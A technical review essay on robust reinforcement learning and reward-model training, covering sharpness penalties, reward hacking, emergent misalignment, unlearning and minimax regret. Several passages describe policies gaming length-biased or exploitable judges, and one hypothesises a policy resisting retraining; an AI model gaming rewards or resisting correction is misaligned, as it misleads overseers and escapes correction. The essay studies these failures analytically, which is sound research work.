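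In a test on general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses 59.2 per cent of the time with gradient regularisation, 52.8 per cent with the KL penalty and 44.2 per cent with neither. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final grades, so if it is biased towards long answers, that bias counts as part of the true reward. Both this test and the summarisation test can detect where a reward model fails to reproduce the grader's preferences, but not errors in those preferences.

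In theory, the second gradient needs fresh responses from the shifted model, but Ackermann and colleagues reused the old ones to save time. Reuse also scored higher, which fits the theory badly. In a comparison on summaries with one seed per setting, reuse scored 58.4 per cent at its best strength and fresh sampling scored 53.0 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to noisier gradients. Both scores are below the 62.2 per cent that the KL penalty achieved with the same model and task, though the runs may not be comparable.

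### Sharp rewards in image generation

Images fit the theory better than text because pixels vary continuously. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim study diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. A reward model scores the picture, and training follows the score's gradient back through the pixels to the generator's weights. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers work similarly, by finding imperceptible pixel changes that greatly change the output. Kim and Sim argue that reward hacking in diffusion models is such an attack on the reward model.

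Sharpness here means the average drop in score when each image moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the score most. During fine-tuning in one set-up with the HPSv2 reward model, sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with scores from PickScore and −0.67 with scores from ImageReward, two other reward models used as stand-ins for human preference. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because anything that grows steadily during training would correlate negatively with a quality score that steadily declines.

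Their method shifts both the image and the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the score, then computes the reward, so it applies a small max-min problem to both. The table shows its effect on AlignProp, an existing method, used here to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 reward.

| Model | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
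| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with flattening | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Plain AlignProp raised the training score but lowered PickScore, which is mild evidence of reward hacking. Flattening improved all three scores. If it had only removed hacks, we would not expect the training score to rise by seven points, so better optimisation is part of the explanation, as it was for the robots.

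In a study, 17 people preferred the flattened versions of two larger models in 57 to 68 per cent of choices, depending on the model, method and question. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for firm conclusions.

### Flat hacks and sharp solutions

In online discussions of evolution strategies, sceptics have asked why hacks should be brittle at all. An optimiser receives only a number, which does not distinguish hacks from other solutions. Noisy sampling may miss a very narrow hack for a while, but one lucky sample with a huge reward would pull the search towards it. There is some evidence against this view from Qiu and colleagues, who rewarded a model only for short answers. Reinforcement learning tended to produce answers too short to be useful, and evolution strategies did so much less often.

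Ackermann and colleagues leave this question open. They warn that if a proxy has a flat but wrong maximum, their penalty could cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no such proxy, but one is easy to construct.

Suppose a judge's score rises with length up to 1,000 words and then stays at its maximum up to 2,000, while readers' satisfaction falls by one point for every 100 words beyond 200. A model writes 1,500 words on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Adding or removing 200 words hardly changes its score, so the maximum is almost perfectly flat. There are also practically no sharp pairs, so the lower limit on the judge's error is close to zero. But readers would prefer a 1,400-word answer to a 1,600-word one 88 per cent of the time, while the judge rates the two equally, so its actual excess loss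 on that pair is 0.33.

The intended solution can also be the sharp one. Suppose a judge gives 1 to a complete proof of 300 tokens and 0.9 to a five-token assertion that the result is well known, and one wrong token reduces the score of either to 0. If each token goes wrong with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the proof is free of errors 74 per cent of the time and the assertion 99.5 per cent, so their average scores are 0.74 and 0.90. The assertion scores higher on average once the error rate exceeds 0.036 per cent. Above that rate, averaging over perturbations would choose the hack, although maximising reward at a single point would choose the honest answer. The example exaggerates, because real proofs remain valid under many changes of wording, but an access code or a line of a program may not tolerate any change.

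A penalty on sharpness can steer a policy away from isolated errors in the proxy reward, but it doesn't protect against broad biases and may favour them. A string of brackets that fools a judge is probably an isolated error, since similar strings don't work. A preference for length is a broad bias, so a policy that exploits it still gets the undeserved reward after small changes.

The rise in the gradient norm during the judge experiment shows that the policy was on a steep slope when it began to hack. It doesn't show that the policy ended up somewhere sharp, so it can't establish how common each kind is. The judge that rewards length would also produce a large gradient until the model reached 1,000 words.

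*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) measured how much room right and wrong policies take up in weight space. The agent, a simulated mouse, had to find cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. In the first stage of training, the mouse moved up or left at random. It then headed for the corner, picking up the cheese on the way if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese.

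The measure is the local learning coefficient, λ. Some of the weights near a policy's own give a return within a set tolerance of that policy's return. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume of these weights shrinks roughly as the tolerance raised to the power λ, so a low λ means that more of the nearby weights give almost the same return. Unlike curvature, λ does not change when the weights of two layers are rescaled. Across 25 models, λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 for the policy that finds the cheese.

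The wrong policies were therefore much flatter in this sense, but they also earned less reward, so they were unfinished solutions rather than hacks. The result is more worrying when the wrong policy earns as much reward as the right one. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, heading for the corner earns full reward, and a preference for simple solutions would favour it. Agents trained this way do learn to head for the corner, and they still go there when the cheese is later placed elsewhere.

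Elliott and colleagues also calculate that an idealised Bayesian learner would prefer the simpler policy until n/ln n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in return, where n is the number of episodes. If heading for the corner reduced the return by 0.01 per episode, the learner would switch after about 250,000 episodes, based on the averages above. No one has proved that ordinary training behaves like this learner, though the stages in the experiment resemble its jumps. Elliott and colleagues suggest that reward models may likewise learn rules such as "longer responses are better" because such rules are simpler than real quality. They argue for this but do not test it.

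Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it malicious on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. Anna and Ed, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, obtained the narrow version by adding a KL penalty that preserved behaviour on other topics. A commenter on their post suggested that the narrow solution is less stable because it has to detect medical questions and performs much worse whenever it misidentifies them, whereas the general solution doesn't need to detect them. Intended behaviour is often conditional too, such as refusing dangerous requests but answering similar harmless ones,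 so it could be fragile for the same reason.

None of these measurements compares a known hack with an honest solution of equal proxy reward. Researchers could do this fairly easily by collecting policies of both kinds with the same score, adding the same relative noise to the weights, and checking which kind loses more reward. Until then, high sharpness is best treated as a warning sign for one type of error, and low sharpness does not guarantee that the reward is correct.

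Varying the situation can expose errors that varying the policy leaves hidden. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary to choose the training levels in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the cheese task, such an adversary picks levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Although these made up only 1 per cent of the available levels, the policy learned the right goal under every adversarial method tested, but not when trained on randomly drawn levels. This approach requires a reward that is right in at least some situations, so it would not help with the judge that favours length, which is wrong in all of them.

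### Correcting a policy that is stable and wrong

A developer who discovers that a reward was wrong has to retrain the policy, which also perturbs it. Whatever protects a good policy from later training may therefore make a bad policy harder to correct.

How much a flat return hinders later correction of the reward depends on why it is flat. If the policy's behaviour hardly changes when its weights change, a corrected reward will have a small gradient too, and learning will be slow. If the behaviour changes freely but in ways that don't affect the old reward, flatness is no obstacle. The models that Watts and colleagues pretrained with SAM forgot less than others that had learned the new data equally well. That result may not carry over to correcting a reward, because a correction conflicts with the old reward by definition, while new data need not conflict with old knowledge. The closest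 test of such a conflict so far is FRPO's on UltraFeedback, where the models that kept more of their safety gained less helpfulness.

Research on unlearning measures this more directly. A developer removes knowledge from a model, and an attacker tries to restore it with a few examples. The attacker is in the same position as a developer trying to correct a stable policy. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed knowledge about biological weapons from a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without methods that flatten the loss. The table gives the share of test questions the model got wrong, so a lower figure means more of the knowledge has returned.

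| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

At 0.37, the standard model had recovered nearly all its original knowledge. SAM slowed the recovery a good deal when the attacker had 20 examples, but much less with 60. The gradient penalty, which is close to the method of Ackermann and colleagues, made only a small difference after three passes. These methods slowed the change but did not prevent it, and 60 examples is very little data for a developer. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM in a similar way to keep hallucinations from returning in models that handle both images and text, so the technique is spreading to cases where the whole purpose is to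 resist retraining.

A policy that almost always gives the same response can be hard to correct by changing the reward. Suppose it gives the newly preferred response with probability q and the old one otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward is then proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is one half and about 250,000 times smaller when q is one in a million. At one in a million, the new response would appear in about one of every 125,000 groups of eight responses, so reinforcement learning might never find it. Supervised training on an example of the new response can still correct the policy easily, because its gradient is proportional to 1 − q, which is almost 1.

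The speed of correction also depends on the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. With lengths equalised, the models could still be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. So the general form of misalignment did not become permanent in these experiments, even if it is more stable than the narrow form.

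A policy might also resist retraining outright. The tamper-resistant model trained with TAR, which lost general abilities during later training, came closest to this. A policy that recognised retraining and acted to prevent it would be a more serious problem than one that learned slowly, but none of these experiments tested for such behaviour.

Developers who keep the model from before reward training can avoid most of these difficulties by training it again with the corrected reward. This requires another training run, and it is not an option for anyone who has only the final model.

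## What stability costs in average performance

A stable policy may earn less than an unstable one when nothing disturbs it. The price of robustness is this loss of nominal return. If π* has the highest nominal return of all policies and πᵣ has the highest worst-case return, the price is

J(π*) − J(πᵣ).

It is never negative, because no policy has a higher nominal return than π*, and πᵣ is one of the policies.

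The loss in average return, J(π*) − J(πᵣ), also has an upper limit. Let W(π) be the worst-case return in the neighbourhood of π. A policy belongs to its own neighbourhood, so J(πᵣ) is at least W(πᵣ), which is at least W(π*) because πᵣ maximises W. The loss is therefore at most J(π*) − W(π*), the amount that the nominal optimum would lose under its worst perturbation. If the nominal optimum is already stable, the max-min criterion lowers average return very little.

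A robot that never slips loses 2 points out of 10 by taking the long route past the cliff instead of the short one. At a slip rate of 0.5 per cent, the short route averages 8.6 if one slip in four is fatal, and the long route averages only 0.6 less. If every slip is fatal, the short route averages 4.6 and the long route averages 3.4 more. For a designer who doesn't know which of these is true, the long route has the higher expected reward if the chance that every slip is fatal is above about 16 per cent.

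### Limiting how much goes wrong at once

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, asked how much of this loss comes from assuming that everything goes wrong at once. In their example, a planner chooses from 200 items to maximise total value within a weight limit of 4,000. Each item may turn out up to 10 per cent heavier or lighter than listed. The most cautious plan allows for every chosen item being 10 per cent heavier. Bertsimas and Sim instead require the plan to stay within the limit when at most Γ items, whichever they are, are 10 per cent heavier.

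With no protection, the best total value is 5,592. Full protection reduces it to 5,283, a loss of 5.5 per cent. With Γ = 36.8, the loss is only 1.5 per cent, and the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 0.57 per cent if the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. The fractional part of Γ means that one item can deviate by only part of its maximum error.

The saving comes from independent errors partly cancelling. Full protection reserves 364 units of capacity, while Γ = 36.8 reserves at most 107. A simpler but looser bound on the chance of failure is e^(−Γ²/2n) for n uncertain quantities, so limiting that chance to 1 per cent requires a Γ of about 3√n. If a robot takes 100 steps, and an independent disturbance adds or removes up to 0.1 points at each one, it could lose 10 points in the worst case, but a reserve of 3 is enough 99 times out of 100.

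There is no such gain in the cliff example, because a single slip does all the damage, so an adversary limited to one slip is as dangerous as one allowed ten. Fine-tuning may also be a poor fit, because an update on one task can move the responses to many prompts in related directions, so the errors are not independent and need not cancel.

### The frontier between nominal and worst-case return

A designer who wants some protection without paying the full price can maximise a weighted sum,

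μ × nominal return + (1 − μ) × worst-case return,

with μ between 0 and 1. It is hard to know the right μ in advance, so Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the best policies for every μ at once. These policies form a frontier, on which raising one of the two returns always lowers the other. The method applies when only the rewards are uncertain and the possible rewards in one state don't depend on those in another.

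The calculation describes a policy by x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The nominal return is the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a), which is linear in x. The constraints are also linear, since they require the visits to each state to match the actions that lead there. Linear programming duality turns the adversary's minimisation into a maximisation over extra variables, so the whole problem becomes one linear program in which μ appears only in the objective. Such a program always has an optimum at a corner of the feasible set. The algorithm finds the best corner for μ = 0, finds the μ at which a neighbouring corner becomes better, moves there, and continues until μ = 1. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, though Xu and Mannor report that the algorithm works well in practice.

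Their example is a machine that wears out. At each stage the owner either replaces it at a known cost or keeps running it at a cost that becomes higher and more uncertain with wear. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, has a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most cautious policy has a nominal cost of 18.76 and a worst-case cost of 25.68, so it adds 12 per cent to the nominal cost and takes 12 per cent off the worst case. The frontier between the two costs is convex because the owner can randomise between policies. The worst-case cost therefore falls fastest near the nominal optimum, by at least 1.8 units for each extra unit of nominal cost.

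Xu and Mannor also drew 300 sets of running costs at random around the nominal ones, which were exactly right on average. Policies close to the nominal optimum had the lowest average cost, but more cautious policies did better on measures that penalise large deviations heavily. So a designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes may want to accept a higher average cost in exchange for robustness, even with a perfect estimate of the average.

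For the robot at a slip rate of 0.5 per cent, with every slip fatal, the frontier is a straight line between the two routes. Taking each route half the time gives a nominal return of 9 and a worst-case return of 6.3. Maximising the weighted sum selects the long route when μ is below 0.63 and the short route when it is above. A small change in μ can therefore switch the policy from one route to the other, and a designer who wants a mix of the two has to specify it in another way.

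The method fails when the transitions are uncertain, because the best policy may then depend on the past. Suppose the robot can reach the start of the two routes either as planned or by being pushed there. With μ = 0.7, it should take the short route if it arrived as planned. If it was pushed, the undisturbed case is no longer possible and only the worst case matters, so it should take the long route. The robot is in the same state both times, so a policy that uses only the current state can't distinguish the two cases. Xu and Mannor give a similar example and conclude that the general problem is probably intractable. Nie and colleagues' robot policies maximise a weighted sum of this kind but choose actions from the current state alone, so they may fall short of the true frontier.

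Nobody can compute the frontier for neural networks, but researchers can train several policies and compare them. Nie and colleagues report results for TD3 with and without random action noise on four robots. On three of them, the noise lowered nominal return but raised return under the strongest attack. The ant lost 218 points of nominal return and gained 1,411 under attack, the walker lost 123 and gained 324, and the hopper lost 268 and gained only 157. The half-cheetah instead gained nominal return and lost slightly under attack. The ratio of gain to loss varies so much across robots that a general exchange rate between nominal and worst-case return is unlikely.

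The policies trained with the worst-case estimate did even better on both measures, so none of the three trade-offs was on the true frontier. An empirical frontier shows what the tested methods achieved, and a better method can move it outwards. A method can also lower average performance without improving stability, as equal random noise did on the WebShop task.

### Why robustness sometimes looks free

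Several robust policies in the literature outperform ordinary ones even without perturbation. No policy can have a higher nominal return than the nominal optimum, so in each case either the ordinary policy was not the nominal optimum or the test conditions differed from those that define the nominal return.

Imperfect optimisation is the best explanation for the performance gains in simulated robots. Tessler and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and Lee and Yoon all found gains without perturbation when they tested robots in the same simulator they had used for training. A mismatch between training and test can't explain those gains, and a shortage of data is unlikely to explain them, because a simulator can keep producing more. Tessler and colleagues suggest that action robustness works as implicit regularisation.

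Theory offers one way this could happen. Petrik and Subramanian (2014), in *RAAM*, study agents that save computation by treating groups of similar states as one. An adversary decides how much each state in a group counts, which makes the solution less sensitive to errors from the grouping. This tightens the bound on the lost return by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, though the actual improvement may be much smaller.

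When data are limited, caution can raise average reward even if the optimiser is perfect. Suppose one action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. Twenty others succeed half the time, and the agent has tried each only four times. At least one of the twenty has almost certainly succeeded three or four times out of four, so an agent that trusts the averages picks such an action and earns 0.5 on average. A cautious agent might subtract 1/√n from the average of an action with n trials. No rarely tried action can then score above 0.5, while the well-tested one scores about 0.57, so the cautious agent picks it and earns 0.6 on average.

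*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) applies this kind of caution to learning from preferences and tests it in a grid world with safe and risky actions, where some actions appeared in far fewer comparisons than others. The cautious version earned 0.609 and the ordinary one 0.570, with 73 per cent fewer constraint violations for the cautious version. But the test environment was also twice as random as the training environment, so the gain could come from handling limited data, handling this mismatch, or both.

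They also adjusted a small language model in a similar way, and its accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 58 per cent. The confidence interval ran from 48 to 67 per cent, which is too wide to detect a modest drop in accuracy.

Mismatch matters for language models because developers train them on a fixed set of preferences and deploy them to a changing population. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences vary between regions, demographic groups and cultures, and over time. If a robust model scores higher with its users, this doesn't show that robustness improves nominal return, because testing with those users perturbs the reward, and the model was designed to handle such perturbations.

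The maths results of Sabbaghi and colleagues fit best with there being many near-equal optima. GRPO and FRPO with λ = 2 both scored 73.0 per cent before the code training, so FRPO had found a more stable policy with the same nominal score. Rahn and colleagues' measurements on robots also fit this explanation.

The measurement is too coarse to rule out a small loss in average performance. A score of 73 per cent on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so even the lowest FRPO score before code training, 71.6 at λ = 0.1, could be low by chance. In the safety experiments, GRPO's slight lead at small KL does suggest a small loss from FRPO.

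### Choosing the radius

A radius that is too small leaves the policy unprotected, and one that is too large makes it too cautious. Suppose the long route has 20 steps, each slip on it loses 5 points, and the robot can instead stay in its dock for 1 point. The long route is worth 8 − 100p at slip rate p, so a designer who plans for a slip rate of 10 per cent gets a robot that never leaves the dock. If the real rate is 0.5 per cent, the long route would have earned 7.5 points, 6.5 more than staying in the dock. FRPO's results on mathematics follow the same general pattern, with its most and least cautious settings both keeping less than λ = 2 did.

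The most direct way to set the radius is to measure the perturbation. For the two routes, the designer needs to know whether the rate of fatal slips is below 0.18 per cent. The designer can be 95 per cent confident that it is if the robot takes about 1,630 steps on safe ground without slipping towards the side where the cliff would be. This assumes that slips are independent and that the floor by the cliff is no more slippery than the test ground.

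Sabbaghi and colleagues propose using measurement to choose λ for FRPO too. The per-token KL they measured in fine-tuning runs gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35 for safety, a range that includes the 0.2 they used. They say a developer could therefore choose λ without trying different values, but this still relies on putting the KL of single tokens into a formula for whole responses.

Measurements leave some uncertainty about the radius itself. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) replaces the single set of possible parameters with several nested sets, each with its own confidence level. Suppose the designer is 90 per cent sure that the robot's rate of fatal slips is at most 0.1 per cent and certain that it is at most 1 per cent. The short route is worth at least 8.9 in the first range and at least −0.5 in the second, so its guaranteed average is 0.9 × 8.9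 − 0.1 × 0.5, or just under 8, which makes the long route narrowly better. At 95 per cent confidence, the short route would be better, with a guaranteed average of 8.4. With a single radius of 1 per cent, its guaranteed value would be −0.5 in both cases.

When the uncertainty comes from scarce data, the amount of data can set the radius. Ahmed and colleagues treat actions as points in a network and comparisons between them as links. Each action gets a range that contains its true reward with a chosen probability, and the range is wider for actions with few links to the rest. The robust policy multiplies the ordinary policy's probability for each action by e^(−κ/β), where κ is half the width of that range, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, a κ of 0.5 divides an action's relative probability by about 150. This radius measures uncertainty about the reward and does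 not show how far fine-tuning might move the policy.

A developer can also choose the radius by validation, training a policy with each of several values, applying a realistic perturbation to each policy, and keeping the value whose policy does best. The final test should use a different perturbation, because the chosen value will look better than it is on the perturbation used to select it. A comparison between methods also needs equal tuning. Sabbaghi and colleagues added SAM to GRPO with its default radius of 0.05 and found that it kept more safety after GSM8K than plain GRPO but less than FRPO. FRPO had a tuned λ, and they report that SAM is sensitive to its radius, so tuning SAM as well might have narrowed the gap.

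Another approach sets a floor on nominal return and looks for the most robust policy that meets it, without fixing the radius in advance. RSOME's *Robust/Robustness Knapsack*, a guide to an optimisation package, presents Bertsimas and Sim's model alongside one of this type by Long and colleagues (2019). In the latter, the planner sets a target value and minimises how fast the weight can exceed the limit as the errors grow. For the robot, a floor of 9 leads to taking each route half the time, a middle point that a weighted sum would miss. If the robot must commit to one route, the same floor rules out the long one.

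A floor on average return is easier to explain to the people who pay for a system than a KL radius is. But nobody knows the highest return a large network can achieve, so in practice the floor has to be set relative to the best policy found so far. A weight on the worst case, such as the 40 to 60 per cent in Nie and colleagues' method, limits the loss in average return less directly, and it still needs a radius because the worst case depends on one.

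### Minimising regret

The max-min criterion can reject a policy for doing badly in a case where every policy does badly. The minimax regret rule avoids this by choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given case is how far its return falls below that of the best policy for that case. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* applied regret to decision processes as an alternative to max-min, and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) proposes regret because worst-case solutions can be too conservative.

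Suppose the rate of fatal slips could be anything from 0 to 0.3 per cent. The long route's largest regret is 2, which occurs if the robot never slips. The short route is worth 6.7 at the highest slip rate, so its largest regret is 1.3. Minimax regret therefore selects the short route, while max-min selects the long one. Minimax regret would switch to the long route only if the highest possible rate reached 0.37 per cent, about twice the max-min threshold. It is less pessimistic than max-min because it counts the 2 points the robot would lose by taking the long route if it never slipped.

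*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses regret to train language models on an unreliable reward model. Its adversary changes the reward but not the policy, so the method protects against errors in the reward model but offers no guarantee about later fine-tuning. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution must be shifted to turn it into another. In this problem, limiting that distance means that the scores of all responses to a prompt may change by a total of at most δ.

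If π(y) is the probability of response y and r(y) its score, max-min maximises

E[r] − δ × (the largest π(y)),

because the adversary does the most damage by lowering the score of the most probable response. Regret leads to a different attack. The adversary raises the score of one response that the policy gives too rarely, so that the policy has missed something better. Minimising the worst regret is the same as maximising

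E[r] − max over y of [ r(y) − δπ(y) ].

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 0.5.

| Rule | Probabilities | Expected score | Worst-case score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Max-min | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Minimax regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Max-min splits the probability equally, even though the reward model scores the first response higher. Regret keeps most of the probability on that response. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly and only gets the size of the differences wrong, the regret policy's true return is at least as high as the max-min policy's. Under this strong assumption, simply choosing the top response would do at least as well as either policy. The theorem doesn't cover a judge that gets the ranking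 wrong because it scores longer answers higher.

The budget δ acts as a radius. As it approaches zero, the policy always gives the highest-scoring response. As it grows without limit, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over possible responses, which for a language model would be almost entirely gibberish. Wang and colleagues increase the budget as the KL from the initial model grows, because a reward model becomes less reliable on responses further from its training data. They set the starting budget from the gap between the reward model and a stronger "gold" reward model on a small sample of responses.

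The algorithm adds a bonus to each sampled response, and the bonus is larger for responses that score well but have a low probability within their group. It replaces the maximum in the formula with a smooth version that it can estimate from the group's responses. The only bound on the error from smoothing is proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible responses. With the model and settings in the experiments, this bound is more than 4,000 points of reward for 200-token responses, so the theory gives no useful guarantee about the algorithm.

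The experiments used a reward model that agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7 per cent of pairs to train a model with half a billion parameters. The table gives each method's improvement over the initial model when that method's gold reward peaked, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL from initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
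| Max-min over rewards | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Regret, shared bonus, growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Max-min was clearly too pessimistic here. Both criteria received the same budget information, but a smaller budget might have suited max-min better. Replacing worst-case value with regret recovered most of the loss, but that change alone left the method slightly below plain GRPO. The method outperformed GRPO only when it also shared the bonus among responses and let the budget grow. The bonus also favours good responses that the model rarely gives, so some of the gain could come from greater variety in training.

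The gain is consistent with mismatch, because the gold reward differs from the training reward. On the training reward, GRPO was well ahead at its peak, with 2.80 against 2.53. The training loss contained no KL penalty, the usual guard against reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't show whether regret would beat a well-tuned penalty. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to set the starting budget and tune the other settings, so a developer with real users would need a trustworthy substitute for it.

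Regret is easy to extend to policies perturbed by slips, because the same slip can happen to any policy. It is harder to extend to a KL ball, which is centred on one policy and has no obvious counterpart around another. A developer could instead define each case as a particular fine-tuning dataset and procedure. Regret would then compare the model's reward after that fine-tuning with the highest reward any starting model could have after the same fine-tuning, but finding that best model would require a separate search for each case.

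### Computing costs

Minimax regret problems are often intractable, even without a sequence of decisions. The method of Wang and colleagues takes little extra computation because the problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, where the adversary can do the most damage by spending the whole budget on a single response. It adds a few exponentials per group, which is negligible compared with generating and scoring the responses. FRPO adds similarly little, while SAM has to compute a second gradient.

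Finding the radius can take more compute than the method itself. For the maths results, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained eight models, one with GRPO and seven with FRPO, and fine-tuned each three times. A developer who repeated the procedure for a new reward would need seven or eight runs of reward training to get one robust model.

With the same computing budget, the developer could do eight ordinary GRPO runs with different random seeds and keep the model that held up best after fine-tuning. Since policies with similar returns can differ so much in stability, this selection might improve stability a good deal without any change to the objective. It would be a fairer baseline for a tuned robust method than a single GRPO run.
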